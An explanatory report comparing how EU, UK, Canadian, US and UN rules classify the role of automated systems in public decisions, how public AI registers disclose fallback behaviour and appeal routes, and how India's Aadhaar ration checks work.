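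In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, over its use of automated systems in an enforcing role. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning through the platform.

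More than 170 drivers complained through a French human rights group in 2020, and the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The dispute is therefore partly about the role the software played, which a driver could hardly have determined from outside the company.

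### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include those in the areas listed in its Annex III, such as credit assessment and eligibility for public benefits. A system can be high-risk even if an official makes the final decision.

In other respects the Act is narrower than the GDPR. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A benefits calculator that uses a badly designed fixed formula would fall outside the Act even if it harmed many people, but Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

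Annex III also leaves out much of the AI in digital public infrastructure. It excludes face matching used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and its entry on credit assessment excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Someone whose bank freezes their account because of a fraud score would probably have to rely on the GDPR. Annex III does cover models that public authorities use to decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

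Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this exemption survived the 2026 amendments. It applies to systems intended for a narrow procedural task, for improving work that a person has already completed, for detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or for preparing an assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal characteristics such as their finances, health or behaviour. Most risk scores for benefit claimants do this, so calling such a score "preparatory" would not remove it from the high-risk category.

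Record linkage is harder to classify. A supplier could plausibly call it a narrow procedural task, but a wrong link can lead a benefits office to refuse a claim.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, first decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system. Regulators can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The test is mostly about intended use, but a system's actual role develops later, in the office that uses it. Article 25 partly addresses this by making an office take on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an exempt system so that the system becomes high-risk. A council that bought a document sorter and started using its output to refuse claims could become legally responsible for the sorter's design and testing. The article is less clear about officials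 who gradually stop checking the output while the system's official purpose stays the same.

The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, and the criteria it must consider resemble the three facts about a component. They include how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, whether people can realistically opt out, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Under the Act, the Commission cannot treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights.

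These duties are not yet in force. They would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The leasing industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include benefit and credit models, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2026. One requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A citizen using a government chatbot will therefore learn that it is a machine, but not necessarily what role it plays in a decision.

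### What the AI Act will require

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

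Neither article limits how many cases one person may handle. Article 26 lets organisations decide how to use their own resources, so an office could appoint well-trained reviewers with full authority and still give each of them 100 cases a day. A regulator could argue that such reviewers lack "support", but the Act does not define the term.

The rules on fallback behaviour are weaker. Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this. These "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a provider can choose another method. Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". In a benefits office, halting the system could mean that payments continue or that they stop, and the Act does not specify which is safe. The provider must use the instructions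 for use to tell the organisation using the system about foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy, but the person affected has no general right to see those instructions.

Under Article 49 of the EU AI Act, public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, which Article 71 makes largely open to the public. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services and some financial firms to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe their arrangements for human oversight and complaints. They must submit the results to a regulator but do not have to publish them.

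Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system is used to make or assist in a decision about them. Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to a personal right to know the role of AI. A person can ask for an explanation of a decision based on a listed system's output if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the human-review rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a person made the decision. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it probably won't apply in practice until the postponed rules for those systems do.

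An explanation does not change the outcome of a case. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to the regulator about a breach of the Act, but the regulator only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision. It does not have to reopen the complainant's case. A claimant seeking a denied payment still has to use an ordinary appeal, go to court, or rely on the GDPR.

Logs may also be deleted before a claimant needs them. Organisations must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A claimant who discovers after eight months that a refusal was wrong could still receive a correct description of the system's role, but the record of what it did in her case might be gone.

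### The United Kingdom's gap and the duty to inquire

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, and in 2025 Parliament replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. When organisations judge whether involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B restricts significant decisions that use sensitive data, and Article 22C sets out the safeguards. Article 22D lets a minister specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement, so a minister could change which decisions the safeguards cover without a new Act of Parliament.

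The United Kingdom's new rules permit significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where sensitive data are involved, whereas the EU prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. Since 5 February 2026, the UK rules have given people subject to these decisions the right to receive information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

These rights do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. Suppose an official reads a model's risk score, spends ten minutes on the claimant's file and refuses the claim. The official was meaningfully involved, so Article 22C does not apply. But the official may not have known that the model was unreliable for people with irregular incomes, and reading the file more carefully would not have revealed this.

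Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of public law can fill part of this gap. The rule requires officials to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. It comes from Lord Diplock's judgment in a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, England. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but it had little time to choose the next year's intake and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to follow an earlier scheme that abolished selection. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against him. He had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

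Applied to AI, the duty to inquire would require an authority to examine the system as well as the claimant's case. The more the authority relied on the system's output, the more it would have to find out. An office that relied heavily on a risk score, for example, would need to know whether the model suited that type of decision and how reliable it was. The duty suits advisory systems because it applies to decisions made by a person, which the law on automated decisions does not cover.

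The standard that courts use weakens this argument, because it leaves the choice of inquiries mainly to the authority. The law does not necessarily require a further inquiry just because it would have been sensible. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, so the missing fact must be important enough to make the decision irrational. An office that had read the supplier's accuracy figures but never tested the model on its own claimants might meet this standard.

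The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this threshold is demanding enough when AI contributes heavily to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where the decision threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate because, once an authority depends on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. Their disagreement matters most when an authority has made some effort but not enough. A claimant could succeed against that authority under Craig's approach, but would still have to show irrationality under Huq's.

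Even a successful claim comes late, because the duty does not require the authority to tell the claimant that it used AI. Someone has to find that out and then bring a court case. The court would usually quash the decision and send it back to the authority, which could lawfully refuse again after making proper inquiries.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government classifies systems mainly by their possible consequences. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of an official, so a department cannot avoid the directive by calling a system advisory. The definition also includes systems that apply fixed rules.

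Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no effect, and any effect is brief and reversible. Level II effects are moderate and probably reversible, level III effects are large and hard to reverse, and level IV effects are very large and irreversible.

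At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at defined points, and a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires contingency plans or backup systems at these two levels in case the automated system is unavailable. This is a firmer fallback duty than the AI Act's, but it mainly concerns outages. A doubtful answer from a working system would not necessarily trigger the backup. The contingency rules also do not specify whether a department should pay or refuse claimants while the system is down.

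At every level, departments must tell people what recourse they have against a decision. The directive does not create an appeal tribunal, so the value of this information depends on the service's existing appeals.

A system's level depends on a score, so a small change in the score can change the level. The questionnaire gives each system a raw impact score, and level III starts just above 50 percent. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the available points for risk-reduction measures, the assessment deducts 15 percent. A system with a raw score of 55 percent would then fall to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The reduction may be justified, since departments earn the points by taking precautions such as consultation and checks on data quality. But a precaution that makes a system somewhat safer can also remove the requirement for a human decision,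 and the claimant has no say in whether that happens.

The directive is an internal federal rule. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, can impose consequences on departments and officials that ignore the directive, but it does not fine them as a data protection regulator would fine a company. The directive also does not bind provinces or banks, so much of the infrastructure Canadians use is outside its scope.

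### "Principal basis" in the United States

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system still qualifies when an official signs the decision, if the official relied mainly on the system's output. It would not qualify if its output was one minor factor among many.

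The memorandum's "principal basis" test is harder to avoid than Article 22's "solely", because adding a reviewer makes no difference if the reviewer relies on the score. It is easier to avoid than the AI Act's "materially influencing", because a score can shift an outcome without being its principal basis. Each agency decides whether its own systems meet the test. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including many decisions about federal benefits, but an agency can set the presumption aside by explaining in writing why a use does not meet the definition.

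High-impact systems need testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and trained operators. Where practicable, they must also have an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. An agency that refused every claimant during an outage would have to consider whether the refusals were themselves a significant harm. But "where practicable" leaves room for an agency to provide no fail-safe, and the agency has no general duty to publish which fallback it chose.

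People affected by these systems should have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, an opportunity to appeal, but they may not know that they need it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 memorandum had also required agencies to notify people and let them opt out, and that its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept appeals, human oversight and the public inventories. A journalist may therefore be able to find a system in an inventory even if a person whose claim it assessed has never heard of it.

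The same study distinguishes a duty on an agency from a right that a person can use. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use, for example, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an employee forgets to send the notice, the employee has broken an instruction, but the resident cannot use the framework to challenge the omission. Similarly, an agency that does not follow the practices required by the OMB memorandum must stop using the system or obtain a waiver, but the memorandum does not itself give a claimant grounds to sue. The claimant has to use the appeal rights in the law governing the benefit, or constitutional rights to a fair procedure.

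The memorandum also does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of the welfare system. Gaikwad and colleagues examined 49 documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They found that North Carolina required AI in its own systems to be recorded and reported, but that the means of challenging and correcting its results were still only advisory. The state has assigned officials and dates for adding the missing protections, so the gap may be temporary.

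California's rules for companies define human involvement more concretely. From January 2027, they will cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An auditor could apply this test to a sample of cases, although it sets no minimum time or staffing level.

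### International guidance and the effect of a label

Many countries building digital public infrastructure (DPI) have no law specifically on these questions, but the United Nations framework for DPI safeguards is meant to be usable anywhere. The *Universal DPI Safeguards Hub* describes the first version, from September 2024, as guidelines with 18 principles, 13 risks and about 300 recommended processes and practices. The framework assigns tasks to governments, regulators, donors, technology providers and advocates at each stage of a system's life. It recommends giving people access to information about a system's architecture, with documentation for every component, and exposing discrimination and failures, if necessary through test cases in court.

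A government could use this advice to require the documentation for each component to state the component's role, fallback behaviour and escalation route. But the framework is not binding, and a test case succeeds only if a binding law gives the claimant a right.

Where binding rules exist, how a system is labelled can determine whether their safeguards apply. Suppose a benefits office's model gives a claimant a 3 percent chance of being entitled, and the software refuses the claim. In the EU, Article 22 applies. In the United Kingdom, the claimant can demand a human review under Article 22C. A Canadian department would breach the directive if the system was at level III or IV.

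Now the office adds an official who confirms each refusal after ten seconds. It relabels the system "decision support" and puts the official's name on the letter. The safeguards in European and British law should still apply because the review is not meaningful, but the claimant can't easily find that out. The Canadian department now appears to comply because a person makes the final decision, and only an inspection would show that the person's role was nominal. The label changes little under the AI Act or the OMB memorandum.

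If the official instead spends half an hour on the case and telephones the claimant's employer, Article 22 and Article 22C no longer apply. The claimant has already had a human review, so it is reasonable that she loses the right to one. But she also loses those articles' rights to contest the decision and to obtain information about the automated part, even though the official may still have trusted a faulty score. The AI Act's right to an explanation would cover her once it is in effect, and the Tameside duty might cover her in Britain. In the United States, her protection would depend on whether the agency still considered the score a principal basis for the decision.

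An organisation therefore has a reason to describe its software as advisory, and the tests that assess the software's actual role require evidence that the organisation holds. The table compares the tests and their consequences.

| Text | Role test | Fallback duty | Escalation right | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | None specific | Human intervention and contest under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise as the authorising law provides | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; national law decides whether public bodies pay |
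| EU AI Act (most high-risk duties from December 2027) | Listed use, unless it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the decision; profiling always counts | Resilience required; backup or fail-safe plans optional | Explanation and complaint to a regulator, but no right to a new decision | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches; member states set rules for public bodies |
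| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | None specific | Information, representations, human intervention and contest | Fines up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Tameside duty (as Huq would apply it) | AI materially influences a public authority's decision | None | Court review if the authority's inquiries were irrationally thin | Court can quash the decision |
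| Canada's directive | Assists or replaces an official's judgement; duties rise with impact level | Contingency plans or backup systems at levels III and IV | Final decision by a person at levels III and IV; notice of existing recourse | Internal government measures |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Appropriate fail-safe where practicable | Timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal, as a duty on the agency | Agency must stop using the system unless it has a waiver |
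| UN DPI Safeguards Framework | No legal test | Recommendations only | No enforceable right | None |

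## What public registers disclose

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries up to September 2025 and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. Where a register exists, its value depends on which questions its form includes and whether officials answer them.

### What the forms ask

The widest comparison so far, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, covers 8,368 records about AI in 72 countries, drawn from 14 national registers and two international collections. All 16 sources name each system and the organisation responsible for it, and 14 also describe the system. Fields that would help someone challenge a decision are much rarer. The study found a field for appeals only in the US inventory, one for risks only in the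 Dutch and US registers, and one for the legal basis only in the French and Dutch registers.

The study distinguishes structural omission, where the form has no field for the information, from reporting omission, where the field exists but officials left it blank. Correcting a structural omission requires a new form. Argentina's register has five of the study's 23 fields, and officials completed all of them. The US inventory has 21, with an average completion rate of 54.9 percent, so a typical US entry still contains about twice as many answers as an Argentine one. The low US rate may partly reflect the rules, which require agencies to answer many of the questions only for certain systems.

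The finding on appeals conflicts with the United Kingdom's form. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the government's guidance for public bodies that fill in the form, lists a field called "Appeals and review" and another for risks. Published British records also contain the appeals field. At least two national registers therefore have a field for appeals, and at least three have one for risks. The researchers may have used summary data from the UK's online repository instead of the full records, which would also help explain why they found British entries almost 100 percent complete. Or they may have merged "Appeals and review" into their broader field for human involvement, since they combined columns that covered similar ideas, but that would not explain the missing risk field.

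The comparison also excluded city registers, some of which cover more. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes a voluntary standard that nine cities in the Eurocities network developed. The standard has fields for how people can intervene in a system's work and how residents can object.

None of the forms in the table below has a field for whether a system escalates, fails open, fails closed or stays silent. The closest question is in the 2025 US inventory, where agencies are to report, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), whether a system has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". The question is multiple choice and applies only to deployed systems that the agency has classified as high-impact. A benefits agency could answer yes whether it pays every claimant during an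 outage or holds all claims for a day.

The 2024 inventory used "fallback" in a different sense. Agencies were asked whether they had a "fallback and escalation process" for people who wanted to contest an outcome, a question reproduced in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) also contained the most direct question about the AI's role. Agencies had to report whether the AI could, without direct human involvement, make a decision or take an action that could significantly affect rights or safety. OMB dropped this question in 2025.

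| Form | Role | Fallback behaviour | Route to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory, 2024 (rights- or safety-impacting systems) | Whether the AI can act without direct human involvement | No question | Process for appealing or contesting an outcome; chance to opt out |
| US inventory, 2025 (deployed high-impact systems) | No direct question | Whether there is an appropriate fail-safe | Whether there is an appeal process |
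| UK recording standard | How the tool fits into the decision; human decisions and review | No dedicated field | Appeals and review |
| Eurocities standard | Type of use; human intervention | None among the oversight fields | How to object |

### The British standard, field by field

The UK standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Central government departments must use it. It covers fixed rules as well as learned components. The guidance illustrates this with a fictional council whose software allocates secondary school places by combining hand-written admissions rules with a learned model that estimates travel times.

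A record has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and contains only the tool's name, a short description, a web address and a contact email. Tier 2 is for readers such as journalists and campaign groups and has five parts.

The part on ownership names the organisation, the team, the senior official accountable for the tool, and any supplier. The part on rationale describes the tool's purpose, the benefits the organisation expects, how it did the work before, and which alternatives it considered. A technical part covers the system, each model inside it, how well each model performs, and the data behind it. The last part lists impact assessments, risks, and the steps taken to reduce those risks.

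The remaining part, on decision-making, is the most useful for someone affected by the tool. It has six fields: how the tool fits into the decision process, what information it gives the decision-maker, what people decide and review, how often the organisation uses the tool, what training staff receive, and how someone can appeal. The guidance suggests around 150 words on how the tool fits into decisions and how people oversee it.

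In the school example, the software recommends places for about 3,000 children a year. Officers check the allocation and can override it, a director approves it, and parents have two weeks to appeal. This shows that the council regards the tool as advisory, but not how long officers spend on each child or how often they disagree with the software. Elsewhere in the example, the council says it counts overrides and successful appeals. Publishing those two numbers would give some evidence of the tool's role in practice, but no field on the form requires them.

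The example also shows how easily an organisation can leave out fallback behaviour. Under data completeness, the council states that no missing values are permissible, but it does not explain what happens to a child whose address is missing. An officer might handle the case by hand, or the child might have to wait until someone corrects the record. An organisation could explain this under scope or risks, but the form includes no prompt for it.

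Officials generally need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. They can redact answers that would create a security risk or help people cheat the system, and the guidance recommends publishing a partly redacted record rather than none.

### A record for Universal Credit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit, and an advance is money paid early to people who can't wait for their first payment. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains that the model gives each request a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review.

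DWP states in its published record that there is no automated decision-making and that a person makes every payment decision. It also says, unusually, that the employee who handles a referral does not see a risk rating and is not told that a model made the referral. This is a safeguard because officials cannot defer to a score they don't know about, though they may still assume that a case reached them for a reason.

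The same detail makes it hard to describe the model as advisory, because it determines which requests get an extra check without anyone weighing its output. An official then decides who gets the money. The check can harm someone who has run out of money, even if it ends in a payment. DWP acknowledges this indirectly by including among its safeguards an analysis of whether the model delays legitimate requests.

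Because the employee does not receive the score, a request barely above the threshold looks the same as one far above it. The system is designed not to show staff this uncertainty. Passing on the score would help them recognise borderline cases but would also encourage them to trust the model. The standard has no field requiring DWP to explain this choice, or to state what happens to a request when the model lacks data or cannot run.

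The record is clearer about what claimants can do after a refusal. They can appeal the payment decision or ask for another advance, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim. Claimants still waiting for the extra check have no payment decision to appeal.

DWP entered "N/A" under training. This makes sense if staff never see the model's output, but it doesn't explain how they learn to investigate a referral. DWP withheld the scale of use under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement, but some figures are available elsewhere. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, draws on internal documents and puts the number of requests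 scored at almost a million a year. A reader would also need the numbers of referrals and staff to estimate how much time officials have for each check.

DWP has defended leaving information out by arguing that departments generally need not publish anything exempt under laws on access to information, according to a decision notice from the ICO, the UK's information regulator.

The record mentions regular fairness assessments, whose results are in a separate document. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment but said the department would retrain the model. Civil Service World notes that the assessment also found the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals.

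The public first learned about the model from other sources. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* reports that the department's accounts and a report by the National Audit Office, the government's external auditor, confirmed in July 2022 that the department used machine learning. Almost three years later, on 1 April 2025, a minister told Parliament that the department was still working to finalise its records, as Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025) shows.

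The missing fallback field matters for identity checks too. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, has published a record for the face match and liveness check in GOV.UK One Login, an app for signing in to government services. The *GOV.UK One Login privacy notice* explains that a supplier, iProov, carries out the checks and returns the outcome. The help page *Proving your identity with the GOV.UK One Login app* says that people who prefer not to use the app can prove their identity in another way. Someone whose face the app fails to match would want to know whether they can use that other way, how long it takes and who can help. The recording standard has no dedicated field for any of this.

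### How entries describe doubt and judgement

When a register has no field for uncertainty, readers have to look for hints of it in the free-text descriptions. *Bureaucratic Silences* did this for all 409 systems in Canada's first federal register, which the government published in November 2025. It identified entries that omit uncertainty, entries that acknowledge it with words such as "pilot" or "testing", and entries that present a system as accurate and reliable even though its task is prone to error.

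One register entry describes a system that uses computer vision to verify identity documents for people who need a Social Insurance Number. The entry mentions that the system works "when certain criteria are met", but doesn't explain what happens to an applicant with a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar document.

The study does not count the entries in each group, and its first group is defined loosely. A department that calls a project a pilot admits that the project might fail, but does not disclose what the software does with a doubtful case. Useful information about fallback behaviour is therefore probably even scarcer than the grouping suggests.

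Canadian entries contain just as little about human judgement. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees, who are supposed to interpret the results, yet the entries rarely describe how staff learn to do so. The border agency's name-matching tool searches different datasets and produces ranked matches and security flags. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The researchers could not tell from the entry whether a flag is a suggestion to the officer or automatically triggers a check. Much of this information is left out by the register's design, since its main fields cover a system's purpose, users, status, capabilities, data and developer.

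For the 2025 US inventory, agencies had to describe the potential impacts of their deployed high-impact systems. Das and colleagues found that agencies left this question blank for 102 of those systems (44.9 percent), 94 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some agencies that answered promised to identify the impacts later, although their systems were already in use. Others named a governance process without describing it, or listed possible errors without explaining who would catch them. The most informative answers explained how errors would be handled, for example through a queue where trained staff resolve cases by hand.

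Agencies reported established training for the operators of only 18.1 percent of these systems. The Department of Justice listed training as in progress in every entry, and Veterans Affairs left the question blank throughout. After an April 2026 deadline for risk-management practices, Veterans Affairs completed its answers for most of its systems and moved the rest into categories that did not require them.

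An agency can also change its account of a system without explaining why. The Department of Homeland Security's Hurricane Score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for the person scored. In 2024, the department reported an established process for contesting the outcome. In 2025, it reported that the law precluded an appeal. The inventory did not show whether the first answer was wrong or something had changed, and someone who read only the 2025 entry would not have known that the earlier answer was different. The department retired the system in July 2026.

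Veterans Affairs revised its description of Nediser, a radiology tool, in a similar way. In 2024, it compared the tool to a junior doctor who drafts reports for a senior one to review. In 2025, it wrote that the tool "always requires human in the loop". That phrase would be true whether a radiologist studies every scan or approves drafts in seconds. Researchers who study only documents cannot tell which happens, because they have not observed anyone at work. A blank training field also does not prove that staff are untrained, since an official may have overlooked the question. Dipto Das and Shion Guha worked on the global, Canadian and US studies, so the agreement among these studies is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate teams would be.

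### Systems that drop out of view

The US inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Because the systems had no permanent public identifiers, Das and colleagues had to match entries by their titles, descriptions and offices. They matched 1,332 systems across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. In 2024, agencies had classified 272 of these as affecting rights or safety.

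By 2025, OMB had merged those categories into a single "high-impact" class. Of the 272 systems, 228 entered the new class. Because the other 44 did not, agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them, and the duties on fail-safes and human review in OMB's memorandum no longer covered them.

Some of the changes may have been correct. FedScoop notes that the new class covers slightly different uses, and that its listed examples omit election integrity, for instance. But outsiders can rarely check whether a change was correct. For 16 of the 44, the agency had to justify in writing why a system that OMB presumed to be high-impact was not. The other 28 were labeled "not high-impact" directly, which required no justification, and 18 of them had none. Even the required justifications could be uninformative. The Department of Justice used the same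 sentence for all 32 of its systems in the presumed category.

Agencies also classified similar systems differently. Two 2025 entries describe PATTERN, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classified its entry as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Because of these rules, almost nothing can be learned about how answers on appeals changed. Of the 1,332 matched systems, only 26 had to answer the question in both years. Seven had an answer in both years, nine had one only in the first year, and one had one only in the second. The other nine changes involved answers such as "unknown" or "not applicable".

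Other systems never enter a register. *Bureaucratic Silences* found no entry under the name Chinook, a widely criticized tool that Canada's immigration department uses to process visa applications. The department may have listed it under another name or decided that it did not count as AI. A register limited to AI can miss a tool that runs on fixed rules. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Nieuwenhuizen that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. They also cite earlier research by Cath and Jansen, who found that the first registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial systems and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Australia's library of government AI uses is open only to members.

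Two lists of the same country's systems can have little in common. *A Global Comparison* compared the UK's 133 records with 135 British records in a European collection and confirmed only six matches, though different names for the same system may have hidden others. Still, a system's absence from a register doesn't show that the government doesn't use it. The GAO, which audits the US federal government for Congress, reached a similar conclusion about the early federal inventories. In 2023, it recommended that 15 agencies add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance.

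### False assurance and useful discipline

Cath and Jansen argue that registers can become "ethics theater", a visible but hollow measure that gives people a false sense of oversight. Some evidence from Germany and the Netherlands supports the charge that they are hollow. Peljto and colleagues audited two German platforms against a checklist based on a proposal for a national register. On one, the federal administration's Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), the fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the researchers examined, with no reason given. The other mainly presents research and industry projects and publishes no information about risks. Neither had an adequate way for citizens to report a problem with an entry. Nieuwenhuizen found that only 5 percent of entries in the Dutch register included a fundamental rights assessment,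 and regulators and campaign groups considered the information of limited use.

An empty field in a register entry does not mislead a reader who notices that it is empty. To show that registers create a false sense of oversight, researchers would need evidence that people relied on an entry and stopped asking questions. The nearest example is from August 2026, when the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the United Kingdom, cited the existence of DWP's published record among its assurances about the Universal Credit model. DWP withheld the scale of use from that record, which also contains nothing on training. However, the IMA had also discussed the fairness assessment with DWP, so it had not relied on the record alone.

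The best argument for registers is that filling them in can make officials examine their own systems. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration made Dutch civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". An official can learn something from writing an entry even if it is of little use to anyone else. The benefit to the public depends on what the official does next. If a department discovers that its appeal route is poor and publishes the entry without fixing it, claimants are no better off.

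The British guidance advises officials to start a record while they are designing a tool, when it is still easy to change. DWP produced its record years after it began using its model, so writing it can have had little influence on the original design.

What officials check when they complete a register entry depends on its fields. An official who has to describe the legal basis will probably look it up, but no form prompts them to find out whether the system pays, refuses or waits when a database is down. A field for this fallback behaviour could therefore be useful even if few members of the public read it.

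The official may not know the answer, because governments buy many of their systems from private companies. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments give to AI suppliers. It draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people from companies and public agencies. The agencies wanted to assess risks, but many suppliers treated the form as marketing or a formality. Suppliers also worried about lawsuits and competitors, and their answers often lacked the detail an agency needs to evaluate the product. The paper concludes that the forms worked better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. To check fallback behaviour, an agency could follow up by disconnecting the database in a trial version, submitting a claim and recording what happens to it.

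## Field evidence on identity checks that refuse service

About 800 million people in India receive subsidised grain, and nearly all the shops that supply it now have machines that can check a customer's identity against Aadhaar. Economists have run two large randomised experiments on biometric checks for Indian benefits, and the results were very different.

### From a fingerprint to a yes or no

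A customer at a ration shop gives the household's ration card number and puts a finger on a scanner. The scanner captures an image, and a liveness test may check that the finger is not a silicone copy. The shop's machine sends the print and the person's 12-digit Aadhaar number to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the central database. Software there scores how closely the new print matches the stored one, and UIDAI replies yes if the score reaches the threshold and no otherwise.

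Slides from UIDAI (2018) show that a service can request a plain yes or no, or a fuller reply with the person's name, address and photograph. Neither reply includes the match score, so the shopkeeper cannot tell a near miss from an obvious mismatch. The ration programme's rules determine what happens after a no.

Fingerprints can be matched without machine learning, using decades-old, hand-designed methods that compare where ridges end and branch. According to Lokmat Times, a minister told Parliament in March 2026 that Aadhaar's newer face authentication does use machine learning.

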